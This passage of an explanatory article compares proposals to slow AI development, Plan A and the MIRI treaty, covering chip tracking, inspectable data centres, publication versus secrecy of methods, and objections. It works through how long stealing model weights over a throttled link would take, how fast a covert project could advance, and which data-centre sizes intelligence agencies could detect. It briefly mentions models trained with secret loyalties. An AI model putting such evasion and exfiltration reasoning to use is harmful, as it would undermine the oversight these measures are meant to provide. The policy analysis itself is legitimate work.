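Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to methods. It aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Under the plan, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would control the supply of new AI chips and move existing ones into data centres that both countries could inspect. They would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI matched the best human experts.

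Companies would keep training models under this ceiling. Regulators would slow the development of new methods and try to make most progress come from more compute, which is easier to monitor.

Under the project's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, nearly all algorithms, code and experiments would become public. Academics and other outsiders could buy compute in the research data centres and experiment on the newest models. The weights and some of the training data would stay inside the centres, and a limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data would make them hard to steal. Copying a model with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about a month using the whole connection. A thief who could use only 1% of the connection without being noticed would need almost nine years.

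The plan gives several reasons for publishing so much. Outsiders could check whether companies were following the rules, and many more researchers could work on safety. Companies would also have less reason to race for new methods that they would have to share. For instance, a company might avoid developing models that reason in a form humans can't read if its rivals could immediately copy the technique. Critics reply that the first company to use a new method would still gain an advantage before others caught up.

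Publishing methods helps anyone secretly breaking an agreement to slow AI. A rough estimate by researchers who say they are not security experts compares how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under three policies. Even with full publication, the estimated leak is below 100%, because some progress consists of large datasets and other things that are hard to copy.

These estimates imply how fast a covert project would advance if it had a fixed set of chips and did no research of its own. At the growth rates in Gundlach and colleagues, better methods account for about 39% of the frontier's progress on a logarithmic scale. The project would therefore advance at about 39% of the frontier's old speed if all the better methods leaked to it, and proportionally slower if only some did.

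| Policy | Share that leaks | Project's speed if methods improve at the old rate | Speed if regulators cut that rate to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Let researchers and edited reports leave the secure site | 47% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Keep researchers on site and cut off communication | 14% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If research continued at its old pace, a covert project would move almost five times as fast under full publication as under the strictest secrecy. If regulators slowed research, the ratio would be the same, but both speeds would be low. The proposal's main answer to leaks is that regulators would prevent companies from developing many new methods in the first place. If regulators failed to do that, the case for publishing would be much weaker.

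A covert project would also need chips. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that the two countries would find 98.5% of existing chips, and estimates that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the rest. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's AI chips was equivalent to about 235,000 H100s, close to the size of the largest data centres. No single country would have all of the missing chips, but the total suggests that the plan depends heavily on how thorough the search is.

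Secrecy also has weaknesses. Researchers can memorise an algorithm, so keeping it secret might mean confining them to a data centre. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, either could use it secretly on a small number of chips. The public would also have to trust a few officials and company employees to judge whether new models were safe. The plan favours openness on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than covert projects, while Scher and colleagues put more weight on stopping new methods from spreading.

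### Objections and replies

A ban on publishing and teaching would restrict academic freedom and might violate the US Constitution's protection of speech. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think this case is exceptional. They cite a 1946 law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever produced it. They concede that the law's constitutionality is unresolved, since the *Progressive* case never reached the Supreme Court. PauseAI compares limits on publishing algorithms to bans on illegal pornography. Governments can ban some information, as in that example, but courts might treat training algorithms differently because the algorithms have many legitimate uses. Plan A would let academics publish, though companies would lose valuable trade secrets.

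Opponents also fear that such agreements would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the ability to track chips and researchers, and suggest safeguards such as narrow legal authority. They argue that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Plan A says that publishing methods would spread power by helping companies in many countries catch up, and would make it harder to train secret loyalties into a model.

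Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead under the MIRI treaty, but argue that a race to superintelligence endangers both the United States and China, and that each could verify whether the other had stopped. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China would have an extra reason to accept a deal, because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. China's gain could make it harder to win support for the deal in Washington.

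Restrictions might also push research into secrecy or into countries with looser rules. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The treaty they propose would deny chips to countries that stayed outside it, and members could impose sanctions or take stronger action against dangerous projects. Hidden research would probably be slower, because its developers could not recruit or share results openly, but safety researchers would have less chance of noticing when it became dangerous.

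Slowing AI could delay medical treatments and reduce economic growth. The MIRI treaty would preserve existing AI services and allow research on specific applications, but the proposal acknowledges that people would lose some benefits, potentially for decades. *Introducing Plan A* argues that its slower path could still produce a cure for cancer by 2035. This depends on regulators allowing AI to reach the level of the best human experts and keeping it under control once it does.
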